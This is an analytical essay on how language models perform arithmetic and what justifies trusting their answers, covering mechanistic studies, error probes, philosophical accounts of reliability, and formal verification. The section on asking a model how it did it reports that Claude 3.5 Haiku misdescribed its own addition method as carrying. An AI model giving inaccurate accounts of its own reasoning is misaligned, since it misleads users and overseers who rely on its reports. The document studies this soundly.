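Dziri and colleagues prove a more general version that allows for lucky recoveries. Let $s_n$ be the probability that the result is right after $n$ steps, $\epsilon$ the chance of an error in a step that starts from a correct value, and $c$ the highest chance that a step turns a wrong value back into a right one. Then $s_1 = 1-\epsilon$, and each further step gives

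$$s_n \le (1-\epsilon-c)\,s_{n-1} + c$$

Applying this repeatedly shows that accuracy cannot stay above $c/(c+\epsilon)$ in the long run. With an error rate of 1% per step, the highest possible accuracies are:

| Chance of recovery per step | After 20 steps | After 100 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 82% | 37% | 0% |
| 1% | 83% | 57% | 50% |
| 10% | 92% | 91% | 91% |

Dziri and colleagues expect recoveries to be much rarer than errors in tasks like multiplication, because a wrong intermediate value seldom leads to the right result by luck. Accuracy would then fall towards zero as calculations get longer. They derive a similar bound for calculations with $n$ independent parts, such as the rows of a long multiplication. The chance of a wrong answer is at least $(1-c_n)(1-(1-\epsilon)^n)$, where $c_n$ is an upper bound on how often different partial results combine into the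 same answer.

These bounds assume that the error rate per step stays the same however long the calculation is, but a procedure can make that rate extremely small. Wei's network multiplied 4,096-digit binary numbers without a mistake because it rounds every value to a whole number after each step. If each step had been only 99% reliable, the network would have had almost no chance of getting one such question right, even if each multiplication took only 4,096 steps. The bounds also assume that errors are independent. A network that fails on the same 1% of questions at every step still gets the other 99% right. The bounds may still be roughly right for current language models on very long sums, where Bie and colleagues found that carry errors occur largely independently.

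Pattern matching might be less affected by the failure of a single part. Suppose 20 rules each support the right answer 99% of the time, independently, and the network answers correctly whenever more than half of them do. It would fail less than once in a trillion questions, even though each rule is no more reliable than a step in the column addition.

However, each real heuristic bears on only part of the answer. For 226 − 68, the rule "the result is even" supports 168 as much as 158, so it can't make up for the loss of a rule about the tens digit. When Nikankin and colleagues switched off one heuristic at a time, Llama3-8B only partly made up for the loss. Several rules might also fail together, for example on numbers that were rare in training.

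A network that computes intermediate results can also have redundancy if several components carry out each step, and Kantamneni and Tegmark compare the circles in language models to an error-correcting code. So the number of steps matters less than how reliable each step is and whether the network has a backup for it.

### Procedures with a limited range

A correct procedure may still work only for some inputs. The Clock may be one, because Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix only on sums of numbers below 100. They also note that Gemma 2 9B, which tokenizes each digit separately, must need another algorithm to combine the digits.

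A transformer's design also limits the arithmetic it can do. *Quantifying artificial intelligence through algorithmic generalization* (Ito, Campbell and colleagues, 2024) represents a calculation as a circuit of additions and multiplications, meaning a mathematical circuit rather than a set of model components. The circuit's depth is the longest path from an input to the output. The circuit for (3 + 4) × 5 has depth 2, because the multiplication needs the result of the addition. The paper relates depth to the number of layers in a transformer, since a layer can use only results from earlier layers. If each step of a nested calculation needs its own layer, a model with 32 layers cannot finish a calculation with 40 such steps before it starts to answer.

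Each layer also has its own weights, so a network that has learned to add at layer 18 can't reuse that component at layer 25. If it needs a second addition there, it has to learn addition again. This might explain why GPT-NeoX-20B did so much worse when Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann included a third number, although that model often failed even to bring the three numbers together.

Neither limit rules out adding two long numbers. A network can work out carries in parallel by finding how each pair of neighbouring columns passes on a carry, then each group of four, and so on. For 64-digit numbers this takes six rounds. A model that writes out its steps also goes through all its layers again for every token, so it can reuse the same weights for as many steps as it writes. But when Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 to write out every step of a multiplication, it still failed on larger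 ones, so being able to repeat a step is not enough.

### Adding numbers longer than those in training

Length generalisation, which is success on inputs longer than those in training, depends heavily on details that have little to do with hierarchy, such as how a network encodes the positions of tokens. To add in columns, a network has to find the digits that belong together, and these are further apart in longer numbers. The units digits are three positions apart in 47+85 and five positions apart in 4047+3985.

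Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, studied the effect of distance separately from that of length. They trained eight-layer transformers to copy ten numbers after a delay of 15 to 25 tokens, then tested them on other delays while keeping the total length fixed. All the networks did well on familiar delays. On unfamiliar ones, networks that used RoPE, the standard position encoding in current language models, did worst. Networks with no explicit position encoding usually did best, probably because each token can attend only to earlier ones, which provides some information about order. Training on a wider range of delays helped, but with diminishing returns. Although the task was copying rather than arithmetic, column addition also requires finding the right digits at the right distance.

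Kuo and colleagues addressed the lack of shared weights. Their looped transformers pass the input through the same three layers repeatedly. They also trained ordinary transformers with 3 and with 60 layers, and both became much less accurate as soon as the binary numbers were longer than those in training. The best looped networks stayed accurate for much longer numbers, so repeating a shared step can help. But the looped networks' average accuracy on the longer numbers varied between runs, with a standard deviation of 9 to 12 percentage points, compared with less than one point for the ordinary transformers, which all did badly.

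Varying the number of loops at random during training made the runs more alike, though it sometimes made them settle on a computation that did not work on longer inputs. The main accuracy figures also overstate how well the models would do in actual use, because they count an answer as correct if any tested number of loops produces it, and a user would not know which number to choose.

Shintani's experiments challenge the case for hierarchy more directly. He trained a transformer with a single layer on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, which contain all 200 entries of the table for column addition. The network answered 92% of these sums correctly in the format it had learned, such as 49+07=056. When Shintani wrote the same sums with an extra zero in front of each number, as in 049+007=0056, accuracy fell to 0.08%.

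Shintani tried several other position encodings, including one that labels digits by their place value, and none raised exact accuracy on the new format above 0.1%. Leaving out position information, which worked best in Nevermann and Gros's copying tasks, gave only 9% accuracy even on the familiar format. The only change that helped was training on both formats, which raised accuracy on the new format to 44% but lowered it to 59% on the familiar one.

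Even after training on both formats, the network could not add real three-digit numbers. In a sum of two numbers below 100, the hundreds digit is always 0 or 1, depending on whether there is a carry. The network had apparently learned to treat that position as a carry marker rather than an ordinary digit. Adding training examples that targeted this and related problems raised accuracy on three-digit sums to between 54% and 70%. The network had practised every small problem it needed, so practice alone does not guarantee generalisation. The experiment is an extreme case, though, because the network was tiny and the longer format uses positions at the end that did not appear in training.

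Researchers can also randomise the position encoding, as in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (2026). In one of its examples, the problem is 50 + 60187731105. The baseline network got the first six of the eleven digits right and the network with random positions got the first eight, although ten of the eleven can be copied from the larger number.

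Zhao and colleagues' networks learned the highest digits first even when they wrote the units first, whether or not the input digits were also reversed. With another design, called encoder-only next-token prediction, the network eventually became more accurate on the units than on the tens. Other researchers have reported that this design handles longer inputs better, but Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the two findings are connected.

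Earlier work had found that success depends on such choices. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), Zhou, Alon and colleagues got ordinary transformers to add numbers 2.5 times as long as those in training by using a suitable combination of format and position encoding, but the results varied greatly with the initial weights and the order of the training data. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) deals with unfamiliar positions much as Li and McClelland did, by drawing positions at random from the full range used in testing.

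A defender of the hierarchical case can reply that the argument requires a network to reuse its steps and send them the right digits, and that these networks failed at one or the other. Wei's network did both and succeeded. The reply is fair, but it makes the argument harder to apply to a language model, because detecting a 7 and then a 35 inside a model that answers (3 + 4) × 5 does not show that the model would find and use the right intermediate values in a longer expression.

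### Different procedures for similar problems

A person who usually adds in columns may work out 99 + 47 as 100 + 46. If a model also switches methods, evidence about how it answers one kind of question may not apply to another that looks almost the same.

Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, looked for such changes in Gemma-2-2b, a small model from Google. They divided additions into 64 classes according to the number of digits in each of the two numbers, from one to eight. For each class, they used activation patching to measure how much each attention head contributed to the answer. They call a model algorithmically stable if the circuits for any two classes $t$ and $t'$ differ by no more than some chosen amount $\varepsilon$:

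$$\sup_{t,t'} \rho\big(\mathrm{alg}(m,t'),\,\mathrm{alg}(m,t)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

Here $\mathrm{alg}(m,t)$ is the circuit that model $m$ uses for class $t$, and $\rho$ measures the difference between two circuits. A larger difference counts as an algorithmic phase transition.

Gemma-2-2b's accuracy suggested three groups of problems, which were those with numbers of equal length, those with one single-digit number, and the rest. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer and tended to be higher when the longer number came first. The pattern of important attention heads was similar within each group but very different between groups. One-digit sums had a pattern unlike any other, and Sun and colleagues suggest that the model has memorised these answers and uses them in longer sums. They conclude that the model changes its algorithm with the lengths of the numbers, and that this may be why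 it generalises poorly.

The conclusion goes further than the evidence supports. Sun and colleagues compared only attention heads, on the assumption that MLPs mainly recall facts, whereas the studies of GPT-J and Llama found that MLPs do most of the adding. Gemma 2 models read numbers one digit at a time, so the digits of a longer number are in different positions, and a model that always added in the same way might still need different heads to fetch them. Under the definition, any two circuits also count as different algorithms if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. The abstract gives four-digit and eight-digit addition as an example of different methods, but adding two four-digit numbers and adding two eight-digit numbers both belong to the equal-length group, where the circuits were broadly similar. Sun and colleagues call their evidence for transitions preliminary.

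Later studies of neurons in the Llama models found more sharing when the form or subject of the problem varied. Naganna and colleagues found that many of the same neurons were important whether problems were written in symbols, words or code, and Feucht and colleagues found one group of neurons used for sums and for calculations with months and hours. These studies used short numbers, so they don't test whether the method changes as numbers get longer. Changing methods isn't necessarily a fault if each method is reliable and the model uses the right one. But a researcher who has found a procedure in two-digit sums would need to check for it in four-digit sums before relying on it there.

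### Circuits found from correct answers

Nikankin and colleagues located each circuit with 100 questions per operation, all of which the model had answered correctly. Kantamneni and Tegmark's patching experiments also used only sums that the model got right. Both teams did this to reduce noise, and it is a sensible way to study how a model reaches correct answers. But in Nikankin and colleagues' study, GPT-J correctly answered only 23% of the additions, so a circuit found this way describes how it handles fewer than a quarter of them.

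Suppose one network uses the Clock for every sum but makes a mistake while carrying it out on a fifth of them, while another uses it for four fifths of sums and guesses wrongly on the rest. A study of correct answers would find the same circuit in both. But knowing the circuit isn't enough to judge when to trust either network. One would also need to know what causes the first network's mistakes and which sums the second doesn't use the Clock for.

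The best reply is that a mechanism found from correct answers can also explain errors. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested this on GPT-J, whose wrong numerical answers were usually off by exactly ten. They found no sign that carrying caused these errors, then examined the 693 neurons that account for most of the direct effect on the answer. These neurons typically raise and lower the scores of possible answers in a repeating pattern. The most common period in the model's final scores was ten, so numbers ten above or below the right answer also score highly. The scores also almost always slope downwards, which favours smaller answers. That would explain why errors of minus ten are more common than errors of plus ten and why the model does worst on large numbers.

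Explaining these errors is a success for the mechanism, since it was found without using them. But Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for the explanation after seeing the errors, and it does not predict which sums the model will get wrong. It also leaves out the wrong answers that weren't numbers, which may be nearly half of all the wrong answers. Nikankin and colleagues' comparison of right and wrong answers was no better at predicting failures.

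Feucht and colleagues' experiment with wrongly answered questions about months shows a better way to study failures, because the researchers could identify which of the two steps had gone wrong. A hierarchy lets researchers check each intermediate result separately, but this helps only if they include the failures in the study.

### Enough rules for a bounded domain

If a model only has to answer a limited range of questions, a large enough bag of heuristics may be all it needs. The usual example is OthelloGPT, the Othello network that Mitchell discusses. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes it as a transformer with 25 million weights that predicts legal moves with over 99% accuracy. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains that it learns from sequences of moves, with no information about the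 rules or the board.

Othello is played on an 8 × 8 board. A player must place a disc so that one or more of the opponent's discs lie in an unbroken line between it and another of the player's own discs. These enclosed discs then change colour. Listing every direction and every possible number of enclosed discs for each of the 60 playable squares gives 960 patterns. A move is legal exactly when at least one pattern for its square is present, so a network that represented the board correctly and had one rule for each pattern would never predict an illegal move.

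OthelloGPT first has to compute the board from the moves, which is harder because one move can change the colour of many discs. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them learn the board layout. If OthelloGPT computes the board with local rules, as in Mitchell's account, it combines a two-step hierarchy with heuristics in at least one step.

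Nikankin and colleagues accept that heuristics are enough to predict legal moves in Othello robustly, but they think arithmetic is different because no heuristic is likely to work for all possible results. An Othello board always has 64 squares, while there is no largest number. That is a good reason to doubt that rules such as "the result lies between 150 and 180" could cover all of arithmetic. But the contrast is between bounded and unbounded domains rather than between Othello and arithmetic. Sums of numbers below 1,000 are also a bounded domain, and Mitchell doubts that OthelloGPT's rules could easily adapt to a larger board. A set of rules can also cover every case even if no single rule does. For example, ten rules for the last digit, one for each possible ending, cover sums of any length.

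Complete coverage is also possible in a bounded domain, but not necessarily likely. Llama3-8B got about 5% of questions wrong in Nikankin and colleagues' tests, even though no number in those questions was larger than 300. Even 99% accuracy may not be enough in Othello, because a network that predicted a legal move 99% of the time, with independent errors, would make at least one illegal prediction in about 45% of 60-move games.

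## What justifies trust in a model's answer

Llama3.1-8B got 98% of Kantamneni and Tegmark's 10,000 sums right. Someone reading its answer to 47 + 85 wants to know whether that answer is correct. A teacher planning to mark hundreds of such sums with it wants to know how often it will be wrong, and an accountant with four-digit sums wants to know whether its success will carry over to larger numbers. Evidence that justifies one of these kinds of trust may not justify the others.

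The teacher needs a record of the model's success under similar conditions. Knowledge of the mechanism might also help the accountant, though an organised mechanism alone guarantees little about untested questions. A reader with a single answer can find out whether it is right through an independent check, for example with a calculator, without a record or any knowledge of the mechanism.

### What a record of 98% supports

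A model's track record can justify trust without covering every possible sum. If a model gets 490 of 500 randomly chosen sums right, its accuracy on all sums of that kind is probably between 96% and 99%. Whether this is good enough depends on the use. At 98% accuracy, if errors are independent, a bill that needs 50 such sums will be free of errors only 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰).

The record is harder to apply to one particular sum, because every sum belongs to many groups whose error rates can differ. If all 200 of the model's errors were on the 1,225 sums that total 150 or more, the model would be right on 84% of those and 100% of the rest. The answer to 47 + 85 would then deserve more trust than the overall accuracy of 98% suggests, and the answer to 88 + 79 much less.

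### Justification from outside the algorithm

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) argues that we can be justified in believing an algorithm's output without knowing how the algorithm works inside. He rejects the view he calls transparency, which requires someone to show how the algorithm arrived at the output. On his own view, computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing an output if and only if it comes from a reliable algorithm, meaning one whose outputs are true most of the time. This adapts a theory of knowledge on which a belief is justified if the process behind it usually leads to true beliefs.

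Durán calls an algorithm "reliable" if it would usually be right over an appropriate range of cases. A good score so far is only part of the evidence for that, so he lists three types of "reliability indicator". The first is technical performance, which includes error rates, validation against known results and a history of successful use. The second is the scientific and expert knowledge that people put into the algorithm, and the third is scrutiny by a community that debates and replicates its results.

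One of Durán's examples shows why he wants all three. In 2016 two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained a network on about 1,850 ID photos to separate criminals from non-criminals by their faces, and it scored about 95%. Durán denies that this justifies believing that a person is a criminal, because the network has no connection to what researchers know about crime. The example doesn't quite fit his definition, since an algorithm that was right 95% of the time would have true outputs most of the time. He can reject the algorithm only because he also requires the other indicators, and because he doubts that the score would hold on larger and more varied data.

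Arithmetic is an easier case than faces because everyone agrees on the right answers and anyone with the model can repeat the test. Nobody wrote the rules of addition into Llama, but people who know arithmetic can test it on the sums it is most likely to get wrong, such as those with many carries. A computational reliabilist can therefore say that we are justified in believing the model's answer to 47 + 85.

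The same view gives the accountant very little justification for trusting the model's answer. Durán stresses that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, had some success in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched those of local doctors. Similarly, a model's record on two-digit sums does not justify believing its answers to four-digit sums until someone has tested those too.

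### Why reliability may not be enough

Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, sets a higher standard. He takes trusting an algorithm to mean treating its output as sufficient for belief, so that we can stop inquiring and act on it. He argues that this requires knowledge, and that a justified true belief can fall short of knowledge. For example, if you look at a stopped clock that shows 8:14 when it happens to be 8:14, your belief about the time is true and justified, but you don't know the time.

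His other main example is a lawsuit over a crash caused by a bus in a city where the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses. Blaming that company would be right most of the time in such cases, but the figure doesn't show whose bus caused this crash, and a court should not punish the company on that basis. Vandenburgh thinks some accurate algorithms provide this kind of statistical evidence. A network that detected Covid in chest X-rays relied partly on the space above the patient's shoulders, which differed between the two collections of images it learned from. It could be right about many patients for a reason unconnected to their lungs.

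To make the standard more exact, he uses a condition that philosophers call safety. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been wrong, which means that it is also true in every similar situation in which the person would still hold it. If $d(w, w')$ measures how different two situations are, the similar ones are those with

$$d(w, w') < \varepsilon$$

for some small $\varepsilon$. The belief about the clock is unsafe because one minute later you would still have read 8:14.

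Sums need a slightly different version of this test. Because 47 + 85 is 132 in every situation, a belief in that answer would count as safe even if the model had guessed it. A better test is whether the model would also have been right on similar questions, such as 57 + 85 or the same sum in different words. If it would also have answered 132 to 57 + 85, the user who asked about 47 + 85 was lucky to get a correct answer.

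Two models that are both right on 98% of sums can differ in whether they provide knowledge. One makes all its errors on totals of 150 or more, as in the earlier example. Its answer to 47 + 85 is safe, because it would also have been right on the neighbouring sums. The other has a 2% chance of error on every sum, so any of its answers might have been wrong. Vandenburgh suggests counting a situation as similar if its probability is above some threshold, but he doesn't say where the threshold lies, so his condition doesn't settle whether a 2% chance of error makes an answer unsafe. He does say that we should not trust a person who tells us what they know 90% of the time and makes things up the other 10%, and the second model has a milder form of the same problem.

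By this standard, a person who adds by hand and is right 98% of the time does not know their own totals. That may seem too strict, but it may be right, since careful people check the totals that matter. Despite their different labels, the two philosophers both want evidence from the setting in which people will use the algorithm, and neither accepts a high test score as enough. They disagree about whether someone with a justified belief that the answer is 132 may accept it without checking further.

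### What knowing the mechanism adds

It may seem that Vandenburgh's standard favours the hierarchical account, because he wants algorithms to be right for the right reasons. One of his own examples counts against this. Suppose a model has to say whether $x$ is 0 or 1, and also receives an irrelevant input $y$, which is 0 or 1 too. It calculates

$$z = x + 0.3xy$$

and answers "1" if $z$ is greater than 0.5. When $x$ is 0, $z$ is 0. When $x$ is 1, $z$ is 1 or 1.3, depending on $y$. The calculation uses something it should ignore, but the answer is right in all four cases and could not easily have been wrong. A bag of heuristics that covers every sum in a limited range would be safe for the same reason. Vandenburgh concludes that strange workings are only a sign that something may be wrong.

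Such signs suggest what to test. After researchers noticed what the Covid network relied on, they tested it on images that combined healthy lungs with the backgrounds of Covid patients' X-rays, and it did worse. In arithmetic, a researcher who found few neurons for results ending in 3 could test many sums with those results. Knowing the mechanism then helps researchers improve the record by showing where it is most likely to have gaps.

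### Asking the model how it did it

A user who can't examine a model's neurons can ask it how it got an answer, but its explanation may not match what it computed. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining the sum's approximate size with its last digit, yet it described its method as the school procedure of carrying the 1. The model probably learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, and learned to add in some other way during training.

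Claude's explanation therefore misreports how it reached 95, but it is still a correct argument for that answer. Six and nine make 15, and three, five and the carried one make nine. A reader can easily check these steps and so has good reason to accept the answer, but the steps give no reason to expect that Claude will carry correctly in the next sum.

Another study seems to support more trust in what models write. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (Kudo, Aoki and colleagues, 2026, Findings of EACL) examines when a model works out its answer. The researchers gave models small puzzles such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", along with three worked examples. The models wrote out the steps, including B = 5 and A = 1 + 5, before answering 6. All the values were single digits, and the models got nearly every puzzle right.

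The researchers trained a separate probe for each layer and each position in the text, using 10,000 puzzles, and tested it on 2,000 others that contained none of the same calculations. For puzzles like this one, across nine open models, these were the ranges of the best probe accuracy:

| Value | While reading the question | While writing the steps |
|---|---|---|
| B (one calculation) | 29–67% | 95–100% |
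| A (two calculations) | 18–26% | 93–100% |

The models had some information about B before they began to write, but probes could read the answer only as the models wrote the steps. When a puzzle included a third letter that the answer didn't depend on, probes recovered its value with at most 44% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B, which suggests that the model did not compute it.

To test whether the models used these values, Kudo and colleagues also replaced internal states with those from another puzzle. The final answer could change when they replaced states in the written steps, but not in the question. They conclude that the written steps faithfully reflect the computation. This is good evidence for these puzzles, which the researchers designed so that the models would need the steps. The conclusion may not hold for questions a model can answer immediately, and the study leaves open whether something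 in the model's state before it starts writing determines the steps.

These results are consistent with Claude's mistaken account of its addition. The models in the puzzles wrote their steps before the answer and could use them to produce it, whereas Claude gave its explanation after it had answered. The two findings also concern different levels of detail. The step "B = 5" shows that the model obtained a 5, but not how it got from 2 + 3 to 5. It could have used circles, heuristics or memory. Claude's explanation was about this lower level, and it was wrong. If Claude had written out the carrying before it answered, it might well have used those steps.

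Written steps can help a reader even if they reveal nothing about the neurons, because they split one long answer into several short ones that the reader can check individually. But when a model does base its answer on its written steps, an error in one of them can make the answer wrong.

### Detecting a wrong answer from inside the model

When Llama 3.2-3B got one of these puzzles wrong, the probes often detected the correct value at an earlier point. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tried to use this kind of information. They studied Gemma 2 2B on sums of two three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000. Gemma outputs one digit at a time, so they focused on the hundreds digit, where most of its errors occurred.

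They trained one set of probes to predict the digit that the model was about to write and another to predict the correct digit. One type of probe reads the model's state as a point on a circle and converts its angle $\theta$ into a digit:

$$\hat{y} = \frac{10}{2\pi}\,\theta$$

In the last layers, the better probes predicted the digit the model gave about 92% of the time and the correct digit over 90% of the time, even though the model got half of the test sums wrong. If the two predictions differ, the model's answer is probably wrong. Most detectors that used this comparison, or that learned directly to tell right answers from wrong ones, were over 90% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

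This could mean that the model represents the right answer internally but writes another, or the probe might be doing the sum itself. The researchers argue against the second explanation because probes could read the digits of both numbers at layer 5 but could not predict the correct total until much later. This evidence is reasonable but not conclusive, since later layers may merely arrange the digits so that a probe can add them more easily. The researchers suggest that the probes improve on partial, noisy information about the result. Which explanation is right makes little difference for detecting errors.

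Detectors trained on plain sums also worked on word problems. Gemma solved problems that need only addition, writing each step as an equation, and the detectors were about 85% accurate on these steps, nearly as accurate as detectors trained on the steps themselves. The best detector flagged 200 of 685 steps, and 178 of those were wrong. When Gemma was told that a flagged step looked suspicious and asked to redo it, it corrected only 21 of the 178 wrong steps and left all 22 correctly solved flagged steps unchanged.

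A detector of this kind would be less impressive on a model that is usually right. Suppose that it correctly classifies 90% of wrong answers and 90% of right ones, and that someone applies it to a model with 98% accuracy on 10,000 sums:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 200 wrong answers | 180 | 20 |
| 9,800 right answers | 980 | 8,820 |

Only 16% of the flagged answers are wrong, so a flag is a reason to check an answer rather than reject it. But 99.8% of the unflagged answers are right, compared with 98% of all answers. The detector gives a user separate accuracy rates for flagged and unflagged answers, which tell them more about a particular answer than a single rate for all sums.

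A detector could find signs of a likely error under either account of arithmetic. A bag of heuristics might produce such a sign when its rules disagree, and a network that computes carries might do so when a carry is uncertain. However, a detector needs access to the model's internal state, which users of commercial models usually lack, and its own reliability has to be judged from its record. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan mainly tested addition, with similar results for subtraction and for one other model, Phi-3. They did not test whether their detectors work on longer numbers than those used in training.

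### Checking the answer without the model

For a plain sum such as 47 + 85, anyone can avoid these questions by using a calculator. If it also gives 132, it doesn't matter whether the model used carries, circles or heuristics. Simpler checks can also catch many errors. One old bookkeepers' test is to add each number's digits repeatedly until one digit is left. Here 47 gives 2 and 85 gives 4, which add up to 6, and 132 also gives 6. A wrong answer of 142 would give 7. The test catches every error that is not a multiple of nine, including GPT-J's typical error of ten.

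A check has to be independent of whatever caused the error. Asking the model again is a poor check because a systematic error will recur. When Yan and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B, some of its errors recurred in all ten attempts. Running a program is much better, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on very long sums showed, provided the model uses the program and copies its output correctly.

A calculator checks only the calculation that someone enters. In the word problem about Weng, who earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, a model might multiply 12 by 50, and a calculator would confirm that the result is 600 even though the model chose the wrong calculation. Much of what people want from a language model is help turning a problem into the right calculation, because they could do the arithmetic without it.

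Formal proof extends this kind of check from sums to all of mathematics, but has the same gap. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. By default, Lean treats 50 and 60 as whole numbers and drops the fraction when it divides them, so 50/60 is 0 and Lean accepts a proof that 12 × (50/60) = 0. The proof is valid, but anyone who reads it as a statement about Weng's pay will wrongly conclude that she earned nothing.

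OpenAI has tested how far such checks can go. In August 2026 it published ten results on open problems, and according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, each had a Lean proof. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that on 6 October the company posted 722 manuscripts on 372 mathematical problems, all from an unreleased model. It withdrew three the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on.

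Lean is good at catching sign errors, but many of the manuscripts had no Lean proof. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results had one. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to be correct or fixable, but he thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about those without formal verification. Lean coverage can also be much lower in a particular field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts and found seven that seemed relevant, but only one of the seven had a Lean proof.

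The dispute about how the model works hardly matters for the verified results, because a valid proof is valid even if a bag of heuristics produced it. But someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. Lean also cannot determine whether a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* points out. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) notes that checking a proof and understanding its ideas are separate tasks. A mathematician who wants to build on a result usually needs to do both.

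A verified proof also supports trust only in that proof, not in the model's next one. For results without a Lean proof, a reader would have to rely on the model's record, and the published manuscripts are a poor guide to it because they leave out the failures. They come from an evaluation of roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve as well. Without the failed attempts, outsiders can't tell how often the model writes a convincing but wrong proof, so they have no equivalent of the 98% for sums.
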